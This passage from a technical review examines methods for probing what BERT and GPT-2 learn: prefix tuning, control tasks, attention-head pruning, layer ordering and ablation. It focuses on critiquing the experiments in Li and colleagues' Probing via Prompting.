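OptiPrompt beat the hand-written prompts by 34 points on the easy facts and by 9 on the hard ones. Much of its advantage may therefore come from the training data, but it also seems to bring out facts that BERT learned in pretraining. Zhong and colleagues caution that some of the hard facts might still be predictable from the training data in ways they didn't find. Training also introduced errors, such as when both AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt led BERT to place Snowdon, a Welsh mountain, in Antarctica.

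The same kind of split would be useful for part-of-speech tagging. Researchers could exclude every test word that is labeled correctly by a table of each word's most frequent tag, and compare prompting with the other methods on the rest, such as "running" in "the running of the office". The table can't help with these words, so if prompting clearly did better on them, that would be better evidence about GPT-2 than a low score on random weights.

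### How many numbers a prefix trains

Li and colleagues' "model-free" method has no classifier, but it still trains a prefix, and it is worth counting the numbers in it. The prefix for part-of-speech tagging has 200 positions, and each position has a key and a value of 768 numbers in each of GPT-2's 12 layers. Training therefore adjusts

200 × 12 × 2 × 768 = 3,686,400 numbers.

The MLP probe reduces each vector from 768 dimensions to 256, pools the span, and passes the result through 512 hidden units to 48 tags. It has about 350,000 trained parameters with one hidden layer, or about 620,000 if "two-layer" means two hidden layers. The linear probe has about 37,000. So prompting, the method with no probe, trains roughly ten times as many parameters as the MLP and a hundred times as many as the linear probe.

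Size doesn't fully explain prompting's higher accuracy, though. For semantic roles and coreference, the prefix had only 20 positions, or about 370,000 trained parameters. That is somewhat fewer than an MLP probe needs for two spans, yet prompting was still more accurate on both tasks. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how much a probe can memorise, as Hewitt and Liang found with two probes of nearly equal size.

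A prefix also resembles a probe in its form. He, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, treat prefixes as a kind of *adapter*, a small trained module inside a frozen network. *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) writes what a prefix adds to a head's output as a second attention that runs in parallel with the original one. For a token with query q, it is

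Σⱼ softmax(q·kⱼ / √d)ⱼ vⱼ, with j running over the prefix only.

This formula has the same structure as the core of an MLP, W₂ g(W₁h), if the keys are the rows of W₁, the values are the columns of W₂, and softmax replaces g. A prefix of 200 positions therefore works like a small MLP with 200 hidden units in each of GPT-2's 144 attention heads. In this sense, Li and colleagues replaced one probe on top of the model with 144 small ones inside it.

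"Model-free" can therefore mean only that whatever the prefix learns has to take effect through GPT-2's own layers, not that nothing learns the task. This may limit what a prefix can learn, but its 3.7 million numbers are more than enough to store a table of words.

Researchers can adjust a prefix's capacity by changing its length, since Li and Liang note that a longer prefix has more expressive power. In their experiments, performance improved up to 200 positions for summarising and 10 for describing data tables, then fell slightly. Li and colleagues used one length per task. Running the control task with shorter prefixes would show whether prompting can keep its 94% on real tags while losing much of its 74% on random ones. Hewitt and Liang got a similar result by shrinking an MLP's hidden layer.

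### What a prefix can store

A trained prefix can in principle hold the lookup table that a control task requires. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) proves that a single trained vector can hold any map from tokens to tokens if the transformer has suitable weights. For example, if the vocabulary has four tokens and the model should answer token 1 with token 3, 2 with 1, 3 with 4, and 4 with 2, the trained vector is (3/4, 1/4, 4/4, 2/4). The transformer in the proof finds the entry for the user's token and converts it back into a token. This vocabulary has 256 possible maps, and an ordinary token in place of the vector could select at most four of them.

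Petrov and colleagues designed the weights for this purpose, and they point out that transformers don't behave this way in practice. But even in an ordinary model, varying one trained vector can produce many different outputs. With LLaMA-7B, they got 24,426 different continuations by starting from each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. When they varied a single trained vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations without searching exhaustively. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) studies a more extreme use of trained vectors, training a vector to encode the full content of an arbitrary text for a frozen model.

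It is less clear how much of its capacity a long prefix uses. Petrov and colleagues found that the model spread its attention over the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input, so the prefix always added much the same vector. They suspect a conflict because the same trained vector has to both attract attention and determine what the prefix adds. Li and colleagues trained keys and values as separate numbers, which should avoid this conflict. But Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* that prefixes learn from fewer examples when their keys and values share structure. Li and colleagues' prefix might therefore have learned even more from its single pass through the data if its keys and values had shared structure.

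Petrov and colleagues conclude that prefixes can bring out or combine skills from pretraining but can't teach a task that needs new attention patterns, because a prefix doesn't change the ratios of attention within a layer. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) gives a similar condition, that a new task must be close enough to the pretraining tasks for the weights to contain the necessary circuits.

This limit doesn't prevent a prefix from learning the control task, because a lookup table needs no new attention pattern, though it is sometimes a good reason to trust prompting. To give "office" its random tag, GPT-2's heads only have to carry the word's identity to the end marker, and they already carry words forward whenever GPT-2 repeats something from earlier in a text. A prefix could learn much of part-of-speech tagging in the same way, because a word's identity usually determines its tag. The limit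 probably matters more for semantic roles and coreference, where the label depends on how two spans relate. Li and colleagues ran a control task only for parts of speech, so for the other four tasks their evidence that the prefix learns little comes from the random model.

The limit is also disputed. In the *PrefixMemory-Tuning* experiments, prefixes performed badly even though they changed attention patterns, so fixed patterns may not be what limits them. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) later argued in *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* that prompts can produce almost any behaviour in at least some pretrained transformers.

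### Models whose contents are known

Researchers can test a probing method more directly on a model whose training they control, because they know what it has learned. They can then check whether the method detects a skill that the model lacks.

Petrov and colleagues did this with a small transformer trained only to sort numbers in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order, but a prefix did not. The model had learned to attend to the smallest numbers first. The prefix drew some attention away from the numbers, but it couldn't make the model attend to the largest ones first. Here prompting correctly showed that the model had not already learned to sort in descending order.

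Genewein and colleagues got a less reassuring result with coin flips and a one-layer transformer that had learned nothing. In one task, each sequence came from a coin with a different unknown bias. The right prediction therefore changes with every flip, and a constant output isn't enough. After h heads in n flips, the ideal probability of heads is

(h + 1)/(n + 2).

With a trained prefix, the untrained transformer came close to this ideal. It also did quite well on a mixture of two coins, where the ideal prediction again depends on the earlier flips. In both cases, its predictions got worse quickly after 50 flips, the length of the sequences Genewein and colleagues had used to train the prefix.

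This transformer scored high on estimating a coin's bias before any training, so a high score under prompting doesn't always mean that the model has learned the task. A likelier explanation is that random attention heads average the earlier flips, which roughly gives the share that came up heads, and the prefix learned to turn that average into a prediction. The same method had very little effect on an untrained LSTM. So whether a prefix can learn in a random network depends on the network and the task, and the prefix's failure on random GPT-2 isn't evidence that prefixes in general learn little by themselves.

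A similar experiment could test grammar more closely by replacing the coin flips with an artificial language. Researchers could train two small transformers on texts made from the same invented words. Word order would depend on word classes, such as noun and verb, in the first model's text and would be random in the second's. Both texts would contain repeated passages, so both models would learn to identify words and carry them forward, and a prefix could work in either. But representing the classes would help only the first model predict the next word. If a method also found the classes in the second model, it must have learned them from its labels.

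## Does pruning attention heads show where information is stored?

An experiment with invented words could show whether a probing method detects what a model has learned, but not where in the model the information is. Li and colleagues tried to locate it in GPT-2 by combining prompting with pruning. They removed a third of the model's attention heads, kept the ones that seemed most useful for labelling a given property, and recorded which layers those heads were in. Their results contradict a well-known account of the order in which a model's layers process language. Judging the contradiction requires knowing what pruning does to a model.

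### Closing gates in a translation model

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues studied transformers that translate from English. These models have an encoder, which computes representations of the English sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. The encoder had 48 heads, eight in each of six layers.

Before removing any heads, Voita and colleagues looked for ones with a recognisable function. Some were positional, giving their largest weight to the word directly before or after the current one at least 90% of the time. Others followed a grammatical relation. In a model trained on film subtitles, one head linked objects to their verbs with 84% accuracy, compared with 46% for always choosing the most common relative position. One head in the first layer mostly pointed to the rarest words in the sentence.

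To test whether the other heads mattered, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate gᵢ between 0 and 1. The gates work like the noisy dials that Cao and colleagues later attached to BERT's weights. Training includes the same kind of sparsity penalty, and increasing its weight λ closes more gates. Voita and colleagues started from a fully trained model and continued training the encoder's weights together with the gates, but froze the decoder so that it couldn't take over the functions of removed heads.

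They measured quality by BLEU, which scores the overlap with human translations out of 100. On a standard English–Russian benchmark, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the score by only 0.15. On the simpler subtitle data, removing 44 lowered it by 0.25. Pruning removed the heads with recognisable functions last, and a subtitle model with 17 heads still had all of these functions.

As more heads were pruned, the functions of the remaining heads began to "drift", and some positional heads started to follow grammatical relations as well. A head that performs a function after pruning may therefore not have performed it before. The remaining heads also depended on what the full model had learned. When Voita and colleagues trained new models from scratch with as few heads in each layer as the pruned models, the new models translated worse.

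### Removing heads without retraining

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained models without retraining them. They first removed one head at a time from an English–French model with 96 encoder heads. Only eight removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and four of those raised it. The largest drop was about half a point, from a score of 36. They then removed all but one head in a layer. Most layers still worked, but the score fell by more than 13 points when they did this to one of the layers that connect the decoder to the encoder.

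Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model". This qualification matters because two heads may add the same information to the representation of "running", such as that the previous word is "the". Removing either head would then do no harm, but removing both would. An experimenter who tested them one at a time would call both unimportant, although the model needs at least one.

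There are far too many combinations of heads to test them all. Michel and colleagues instead ranked the heads by an importance score. They multiplied the output of each head h by a number ξₕ, which is normally 1, and calculated

Iₕ = E |∂L/∂ξₕ|,

where L is the model's loss on one example and E is the average over examples. The derivative measures how strongly the loss reacts to a slight change in the head's output. Without the absolute value, a head that helps on one sentence and hurts equally on another would score zero.

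They removed heads in order of this score, 10% at a time. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads without a noticeable effect, and a BERT model fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another could lose 40%. Beyond these points, performance fell sharply. The effects of removing single heads had a correlation above 0.5 between two test sets, which is some evidence that the same heads matter on different kinds of text.

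However, a derivative describes the effect of small changes to the complete model, so it may not show which heads matter once dozens of others have been removed.

### Choosing how many heads to keep

It is easier to compare which heads matter for two linguistic properties when the same number of heads is kept for each. This is difficult with gates because λ controls the number only indirectly. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, found that raising λ from 0.0009 to 0.0014 reduced the number of open gates in BERT from 30 to 11, and that no value of λ kept more than 117 of the 144 heads.

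Their own method lets the researcher fix the number of heads, K. Each head has a trained importance, and the gates are calculated like this at every training step:

1. The algorithm adds random noise to each head's importance, which gives a score rₕ.
2. A softmax turns the scores into shares that sum to one: gₕ = exp(rₕ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ). The *temperature* τ controls how much of the total goes to the highest score.
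3. The algorithm adds log(1 − gₕ) to each score. This is a large negative number for a head that has just received nearly the whole total, so that head drops out of the next round.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until there have been K rounds. A head's gate is the sum of its shares.

The gates always add up to K. Suppose three heads have importance scores of 2, 1 and 0, and K is 2. At a temperature of 0.5, their gates are about 0.99, 0.87 and 0.14. At 0.1, they are almost 1, 1 and 0. Training starts at a high temperature, where small changes to the scores change the gates smoothly. The temperature is then gradually lowered until K gates are close to 1 and the rest are close to 0.

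Using this method, Li and colleagues found that BERT can lose far more heads than Michel and colleagues had estimated. With 24 heads left, accuracy on the same sentence task stayed above 70% with learned importances but fell below 50% with the derivative-based scores. When they trained BERT's weights together with the importances, 12 heads were enough to keep accuracy within 5.5 points of the full model's. Most of the remaining heads were in layers 3 to 7, and the top three layers were the first to lose theirs.

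### The order of BERT's layers

A traditional language-processing pipeline tags parts of speech, parses the sentence, and then uses the results for later tasks such as labeling semantic roles and resolving coreference. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, claimed that BERT's layers follow much the same order, with basic syntax in lower layers and meaning in higher ones.

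They used edge probing and gave the probe a weighted mixture of all the layers. A token's vector in this mixture is

h = γ Σ s_ℓ h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is its representation at layer ℓ, γ is a trained scaling factor, and the weights s_ℓ sum to one. Training adjusts the weights together with the probe. Tenney and colleagues took a high weight as evidence that a layer contains more information about the task. They summarised the weights by their *centre of gravity*, which is the average layer:

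Σ ℓ · s_ℓ.

If layer 2 has a weight of 0.2, layer 5 has 0.5 and layer 10 has 0.3, the centre of gravity is 0.4 + 2.5 + 3.0 = 5.9.

The second measure, the *expected layer*, comes from a series of probes. The first uses only layer 0, the next uses layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. Adding each layer improves F1 by some amount, and the expected layer is the average of the layer numbers weighted by these improvements. If F1 rises by 6 points at layer 1, 3 points at layer 2 and 1 point at layer 10, the expected layer is (6 + 6 + 10)/10 = 2.2.

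Both measures gave the same order for five tasks: part of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Named entities were harder to place because many could be labelled at layer 1, but the scores kept improving in much higher layers.

Even within this one study, the measures gave the same order of properties but different depths at which BERT "stores" them. In the 24-layer version of BERT, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, whereas the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think shallow clues are enough to label many examples in the early layers, while harder examples need later ones.

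The order is also an average over many sentences. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes on lower layers labelled "Toronto" as a place. Higher up, the probes identified it as the thing being "smoked" and then relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team, so the semantic role came before the entity type. Tenney and colleagues called their work exploratory and warned that finding a pattern doesn't show how the model uses it.

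### Support from pruned weights, and a challenge

Cao and colleagues found a similar order without using a classifier to measure layers. They pruned BERT as heavily as they could while keeping accuracy within 10% of fine-tuning, then counted the weights that remained in each layer's attention heads. The remaining weights were lowest in the network for part-of-speech tagging, followed by dependency parsing and then named entities.

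They also pruned a BERT whose layers they had randomly reset. Its surviving weights were spread evenly over the layers, so the order in the pretrained model can't simply be an effect of the pruning method. However, the study covered only three tasks and didn't include semantic roles or coreference, which are supposed to come late in the pipeline.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the evidence and concluded that the claimed separation between layers "lacks conclusive empirical support". They introduced a probe, GridLoc, which accounts for token positions, training rounds and random seeds as well as layers. It detected other regularities stronger than the one based on depth. Niu and colleagues still think that BERT's structure has a linguistic basis, but they doubt that layers alone can explain it.

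### Three maps of GPT-2

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li and colleagues tested the pipeline claim on GPT-2 with an MLP probe, a linear probe and prompting. For the MLP probe, they computed the centre of gravity from the trained mixing weights, as Tenney and colleagues had. For the linear probe and prompting, they used differentiable subset pruning to keep 96 of GPT-2's 144 heads, which they called the *essential heads* for a task. They then computed the centre of gravity from each layer's share of these heads. For example, if 12 of the 96 were in layer 3, that layer would have a weight of 0.125. They averaged the results over five runs with different random seeds.

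| Method | Basis of the centre of gravity | Order, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| MLP probe | Mixing weights | Part of speech, constituents, semantic roles, named entities, coreference |
| Linear probe | Essential heads | Semantic roles, constituents and coreference (all below part of speech); part of speech; named entities |
| Prompting | Essential heads | Semantic roles, coreference, constituents, named entities, part of speech |

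The MLP probe reproduced the pipeline fairly well, but prompting put part of speech, the pipeline's first step, at the very top. Li and colleagues noted that Gupta and colleagues (2020) and Zhou and Srikumar (2021), who used no trained classifiers, had also found syntax in higher layers than the pipeline suggests.

Li and colleagues concluded that the choice of method can drastically change the order, and that researchers should be cautious about claims based on a single method. They sensibly recommended using several, but these three methods measure different things, so using them together can't settle the matter.

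Prompting and the linear probe agree on the order of at least six of the ten possible pairs of tasks, although Li and colleagues described prompting's order as entirely different from those of both classifiers. Prompting and the linear probe both put semantic roles, constituents and coreference below part of speech and named entities. Prompting and the MLP probe agree on only three pairs. Much of this disagreement may be because prompting and the linear probe count heads, while the MLP probe weights layers.

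### How far the centre can move

Keeping two thirds of the heads limits how much the sets of kept heads can differ between tasks. Any two sets of 96 heads out of 144 must share at least 48, and two sets chosen at random would share 64 on average.

The centre of gravity can't move far either. It ranges from an average layer of 4.5, if all the heads in layers 1 to 8 survive, to 8.5, if all the heads in layers 5 to 12 survive. A random choice would give about 6.5. The MLP probe's centre can lie anywhere from 1 to 12, because training could in principle put all the weight on any one layer. Its numbers are therefore not on the same scale as those of the other two methods, and only the order of the tasks can be compared.

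An average also hides the shape of the distribution. If half of the weight is on layer 1 and half on layer 12, the centre of gravity is 6.5, the same as when the weight is spread evenly over all twelve layers. Tenney and colleagues found that the weights for some semantic tasks were close to even, so the centre of gravity for those tasks is near the middle because the information has no particular location.

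Fixing K at 96 also means that some "essential" heads may not be needed. If a task requires only 30 heads, the method must still keep 66 others, and small differences in training might decide which ones. This seems most likely for part of speech, because Tenney and colleagues found that 89% of the tags were already correct at layer 0, before any attention heads. The heads kept for this task could then be weak evidence of where the model processes parts of speech.

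Ninety-six heads may be too few for labeling semantic roles. Prompting's accuracy on this task fell from 85.5% with all the heads to 70.3% with only the essential ones, a much larger drop than on the other four tasks. The map for this task is therefore based on a model that has lost a good part of its ability to do it.

Researchers could check how arbitrary the choice of heads is by comparing the five runs for each task. Two runs on the same task would share close to 96 heads if the method chose consistently, but only about 64 if it chose at random, even if the average layer was similar in both runs. Researchers could also repeat the analysis with a much smaller K. With 12 heads, the average layer could be anywhere from 1 to 12, and fewer heads would be kept only to reach K.

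### The prefix learns while the heads disappear

Li and colleagues trained the prefix and the pruning together. They kept GPT-2's own weights fixed, which prevents the kind of drift that Voita and colleagues saw when they retrained their encoder. But the prefix can adapt to whichever heads remain, and it adds trained keys and values to each of them.

For part of speech, constituents and named entities, the 200-position prefix added 25,600 trained numbers to each head, and pruning a head removes them too. A head might therefore survive pruning because GPT-2 uses it to process grammar, or because its prefix numbers hold information learned from the labels.

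The order of the tasks gives some reason to take this seriously. Li and colleagues used a prefix of only 20 positions for semantic roles and coreference, the two tasks that prompting placed lowest, and 200 positions for the other three. This could be a coincidence, since a random order would put those two tasks at the bottom one time in ten. They are also the only two tasks with a pair of spans, which may affect the order too. The linear probe has no prefix, and it also placed semantic roles and coreference below part of speech, so prefix length can't be the whole explanation. Repeating the experiment with one prefix length for all five tasks would show how much it contributes.

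The control task could help here as well, because a prefix can learn its random tags on pretrained GPT-2. Cao and colleagues used a random network as their control, but that would be of little use with prompting, because a prefix learns almost nothing on such a network. If researchers pruned for the random tags and kept nearly the same heads as for real parts of speech, those heads would probably be the ones that identify words and carry them to the end marker. Heads kept only for the real tags would be better candidates for processing grammar.

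### Heads move information, and other parts transform it

After the attention heads, every transformer layer has a *feed-forward* network, which processes each token's vector separately. Head pruning does not change these networks. Michel and colleagues estimated that attention accounts for about a third of the parameters in the models they pruned, so a map of the heads leaves out most of their parameters.

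In "the running of the office", a head in layer 2 might copy information about "the" to the position of "running", and the feed-forward network in layer 5 might combine it with the word's identity to represent "running" as a noun. In that case, removing the head would stop the model from recognising the noun, so pruning would identify layer 2. A linear probe on each layer would first detect the noun tag at layer 5. An MLP probe might combine the two clues itself and detect the tag at layer 2. If later layers kept the information unchanged, every probe above layer 5 would detect it too.

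None of these results would be wrong. The surviving heads show where the model moves information needed for the task, while probes show where a particular classifier can extract the answer. Calling either location the place where the model stores parts of speech is misleading. In prompting, the heads also have to move the answer to the end marker, a step GPT-2 may not need when it processes ordinary text.

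The remaining heads may also behave differently than they did in the full model. Kumon and Yanaka's small transformer, for example, translated new sentences better after a mask removed parts of it. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) describes one way removal could help. With the ordinary softmax, a head's weights must sum to one, so even when no token is relevant, the head still attends to something and adds noise. This fits Michel and colleagues' finding that half of the removals that had a significant effect improved the translation.

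*Specialization of softmax attention heads* is a theoretical study of a simplified attention layer. When the layer used variants of softmax that let a head output almost nothing, the heads specialised strongly, and about one head per hidden feature was enough. In such a model, pruning would nearly reveal which head does what. GPT-2 uses the ordinary softmax, with which heads specialise less clearly.

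### Newer models

The pipeline order has some support from more recent models. In *Echoes of BERT*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, ranging from BERT and GPT-2 to Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, layer by layer on eight tasks. They report that the hierarchical organisation persists, which makes it less likely that the order is peculiar to BERT. But like Tenney and colleagues, they measured what classifiers can extract from each layer, so their results don't explain why counting heads gave a different order for GPT-2.

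Recent work on attention heads gives less reason to expect a simple map of where information is stored. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites a 2025 study by Nam and colleagues, who trained gates to identify which heads help with a task and which interfere. They found that a head's effect can depend on the context and on the other heads. A head could therefore be essential or useless depending on which other heads remain after pruning, and its layer would be a poor guide to what it does. Pruning the heads of some of Li and Subramani's models for the same eight tasks would show whether the two kinds of map also disagree in models newer than GPT-2.

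## Does removing heads show that the model uses the information?

Even an accurate map of where a model processes parts of speech would not show that the model needs them to predict text. Barez and colleagues describe the probing studies of 2016 to 2019 as a rich catalogue of information present in activations, but advise care in drawing conclusions from its presence. To test whether a model uses a property, researchers have to remove it. Li and colleagues tried to do this by removing each property's essential heads from GPT-2. Their results are evidence of use only if this removed the property and little else.

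### Information that a model does not need

A probe can recover information that plays no part in a model's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They built training sets in which a property such as verb tense never varied, so it could not help a model choose an answer. Probes still recovered the property from the trained models. Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors, since the vector for "was" differs from the vector for "is" whether or not the task involves tense. In synthetic tasks, probes even recovered properties that occurred in the data only as random noise.

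A network tends to keep irrelevant information because training changes its weights in ways that improve its answers, and deleting that information usually doesn't improve them.

### Erasing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed testing for use by making a representation "forget" a property. For parts of speech in BERT, the method works like this:

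1. Train a linear probe to predict parts of speech from BERT's vectors. The probe has a row of weights w for each tag, and each row is a direction in the space of vectors.
2. Remove these directions from every vector. For a single direction, the new vector is h′ = h − ((w·h)/(w·w)) w.
3. Train a new linear probe on the altered vectors. If it still does better than guessing, remove its directions too, and continue until no linear probe succeeds.
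4. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure how much worse the predictions get.

Suppose w is (0.6, 0.8) and a word's vector h is (5, 5). Then w·h is 7, w·w is 1, and the new vector is (5 − 4.2, 5 − 5.6), or (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with w is zero. The same happens to every other word's vector, so a probe that relied on w now gives all words the same score. Ravfogel and colleagues developed the repeated projection in earlier work and called it iterative nullspace projection.

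Removing directions damages the model whatever information they encode. With 45 part-of-speech tags, one round can remove 45 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and several rounds can remove hundreds. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of random directions. If that hurts the predictions just as much, the damage isn't specific to parts of speech. In another control, they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained the layers after the erasure. If the predictions recover, the damage probably came from losing the labels.

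Elazar and colleagues found that high probe accuracy for a property does not mean that BERT uses that property to predict words. They also used the method to re-examine Tenney and colleagues' claim that BERT's layers follow the traditional NLP pipeline.

However, linear erasure can miss some of the ways a model uses a property. It can leave behind information that only a non-linear classifier could read, and later layers might still use that information. Erasing a property just before the word-prediction layer also tests only whether that last layer uses it. BERT may already have used the noun reading of "running" in a middle layer to determine which word should follow, in which case erasing the tag at the top would have no effect.

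### Choosing a behaviour that needs the property

Predicting words is also a very broad test. A model can guess many words with little grammar, so losing a property it uses may barely change its average score. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) instead tested a behaviour that depends on the property. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, so a model can't reliably choose "are" over "is" without the noun's number.

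When Lasri and colleagues erased grammatical number from BERT's representations, BERT got worse at choosing the verb form. They concluded that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number for this task. They also found that BERT encodes number separately for nouns and verbs, and identified the layers in which the information passes from a noun to its verb.

This is much better evidence of use than a high probe score, though it covers only one property and one behaviour. Researchers could similarly improve broader experiments by measuring the loss on words where the property should matter, such as verbs for number or pronouns for coreference, instead of averaging it over all words.

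### Removing a property's heads from GPT-2

Li and colleagues removed heads from the model instead of directions from its vectors. For each of their five tasks, they switched off the 96 heads that pruning had selected as essential and left the other 48 running. They measured the model's loss on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, without any prefix. For comparison, they measured the loss with 48 randomly chosen heads.

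| Heads removed | Loss | Rise over full GPT-2 | Rise beyond random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.42 | | |
| 96 random heads | 6.94 | 3.52 | |
| Essential for semantic roles | 7.04 | 3.62 | 0.10 |
| Essential for constituents | 7.17 | 3.75 | 0.23 |
| Essential for part of speech | 7.21 | 3.79 | 0.27 |
| Essential for coreference | 7.39 | 3.97 | 0.45 |
| Essential for named entities | 7.64 | 4.22 | 0.70 |

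All five rises exceed the random one. Li and colleagues concluded that all five properties are useful for language modelling and that named entities are the most useful.

But removing random heads accounts for most of each rise, from 83% for named entities to 97% for semantic roles. The loss is in natural logarithms, so full GPT-2's loss of 3.42 means that it typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 31. That probability falls to about 1 in 1,030 with 48 random heads removed, and to about 1 in 2,080 with the entity heads removed. The experiment therefore compares one badly broken model with another, and heads that matter in a working model might matter much less in a broken one.

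Subtracting the random rise doesn't isolate the property either, because a random choice of 96 heads includes, on average, 64 of the 96 that are essential for any given task. The extra 0.70 is therefore roughly the effect of removing the remaining 32 entity heads instead of 32 others. In this respect the baseline is too severe, and 0.70 could be an underestimate of how much the entity heads matter.

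Other features of the design make the differences harder to trust. The code that Li and colleagues published draws the random heads from the whole network, without matching the number of entity heads removed from each layer. If the entity heads are concentrated in a few layers, some of the extra damage may come from emptying those layers. The paper doesn't report the spread of the losses, so it is unclear whether the 0.10 for semantic roles is more than chance. Any two sets of essential heads also overlap by at least half, so removing one property's heads removes many of another's.

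Essential heads may also be useful for reasons unrelated to the property. Some probably just identify words and carry them to the end marker. GPT-2 needs similar abilities to predict ordinary text, for example when a name from an earlier sentence comes up again. Li and colleagues acknowledge that removing the heads may remove other information, and they treat the losses only as an indicator of relative importance.

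Pruning heads for the control task's random tags would be a useful check here too. If removing the heads selected for those tags also raised the loss to about 7.21, the result for real parts of speech would be no evidence that GPT-2 uses grammar. The published code can already prune for the random tags, so this would take little extra work.

### Did the information disappear?

The loss is evidence about a property only if removing the heads eliminated that property. To check this, Li and colleagues ran prompting on the 48 remaining heads. The table compares accuracy, in per cent, with the scores for guessing.

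| Task | 96 essential heads | 48 other heads | Most common label | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 93.21 | 1.9 | 12.58 | 2.08 |
| Constituents | 84.61 | 7.66 | 35.66 | 3.33 |
| Named entities | 90.00 | 4.50 | 15.91 | 5.56 |
| Semantic roles | 70.34 | 1.74 | 33.36 | 1.52 |
| Coreference | 85.50 | 58.14 | 78.33 | 50.00 |

They concluded that the model could no longer predict any of the properties. The scores are suspiciously low, though. The 1.9% score on parts of speech is close to what picking one of the 48 tags at random would give.

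So the 48 heads fail even to produce the most common label. Doing so requires no information about the sentence, and the prefix had learned to do it on random GPT-2. This suggests that the prefix no longer worked. If so, the result can't show whether GPT-2's vectors still contain parts of speech.

The code shows how this could happen. At every training step, it used only the 96 heads that ranked highest at that moment. The prefix numbers for the other 48 had no effect on the answer, so training could not fit them to the task. Removing the 96 heads also removed two thirds of the prefix, so the test on the 48 heads depended entirely on the remaining third, which had hardly been useful before.

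This explanation assumes that Li and colleagues reused the prefix they had trained with the essential heads. Their code can either load a saved prefix or train a new one for the remaining heads, and neither the paper nor the code's instructions specify which they did. Reuse seems more likely, because a new prefix would presumably have learned to predict at least the most common label.

Most of the part-of-speech information almost certainly survived the removal of the heads, because a word's own vector still passes up through the network without them, and the word's identity usually determines its tag. To show that a property is gone, researchers would have to train a new probe on the pruned model, as Elazar and colleagues did after each round of erasure.

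### Does probe accuracy predict importance?

Li and colleagues present the rises in loss as further evidence that a property's probe accuracy doesn't reflect its importance. The order by prompting accuracy is part of speech, named entities, coreference, constituents, and semantic roles. Ranking the properties by the rise in loss instead moves part of speech from first to third and leaves the others in the same order.

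These orders differ only in the place of part of speech, and they agree on eight of the ten pairs of tasks. Taken at face value, this suggests that accuracy predicts importance fairly well.

But raw accuracy is a poor basis for comparing tasks, since always giving the most common label scores 78% on coreference. Ranked by how far accuracy exceeds each task's most-common-label baseline, the tasks are part of speech (81.7 points), named entities (77.9), semantic roles (52.1), constituents (51.0) and coreference (12.2). This order matches the order of the losses on five of the ten pairs of tasks, as many as expected by chance. With only five tasks and such uncertain losses, the experiment can't settle the question.

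### General limits of ablation

Some of these problems affect any experiment that removes part of a network, including the problem of what to put in its place. Li and colleagues' code replaces a removed head's output with zeros, but a working head might never produce zeros.

Suppose one number in a head's output is always close to 5, whatever the sentence. It contains almost no information about the sentence, but the later layers were trained with that 5 present. Replacing it with 0 could disrupt them badly, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the head carried something important. Using zeros also made subnetwork probing more likely to find a circuit that didn't exist when Conmy and colleagues tested it on a scrambled network.

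Researchers have several alternatives:

| Replacement | What later layers receive | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing from the head | May be unlike anything in training |
| Mean | The head's average output over many texts | The average may itself be an unusual value |
| Resampled | The head's output on another, randomly chosen text | May add misleading information |
| Optimal | The constant output that gives the lowest loss | Researchers have to search for it |

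In the example above, replacing the head's output with its mean would keep the 5 and remove only the variation between sentences. A resampled value would also be close to 5. But if the head normally indicates whether a noun is singular or plural, resampling could give the model the signal for "plural" in a sentence about one office, and the model might do worse than with no information.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the last option. (This is yet another Li.) If L(a) is the model's loss on a text when a component's output is fixed at a, the component's importance is

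Δ = minₐ E L(a) − E L(full model).

Zero and the mean are both constants, so the best constant can't give a higher loss than either of them. Its average loss also can't exceed that of resampling, because the minimum of E L(a) is never above the average of E L(a) over the resampled values of a. Optimal ablation therefore removes the damage caused only by a bad choice of replacement.

It would be practical for the experiment on GPT-2. Each head outputs 64 numbers, so 96 heads would need 6,144 constants, which researchers could train on ordinary text without grammatical labels. If the loss with random heads then fell from 6.94 to, say, 5, the differences between properties would be easier to interpret.

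Replacing a component's output with zeros tends to make the component look too important, but a network can also make it look unimportant by compensating for its loss. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called this the *Hydra effect*. When they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer could make up for part of the damage, even in models trained without dropout, which would have given the network practice at working with missing parts.

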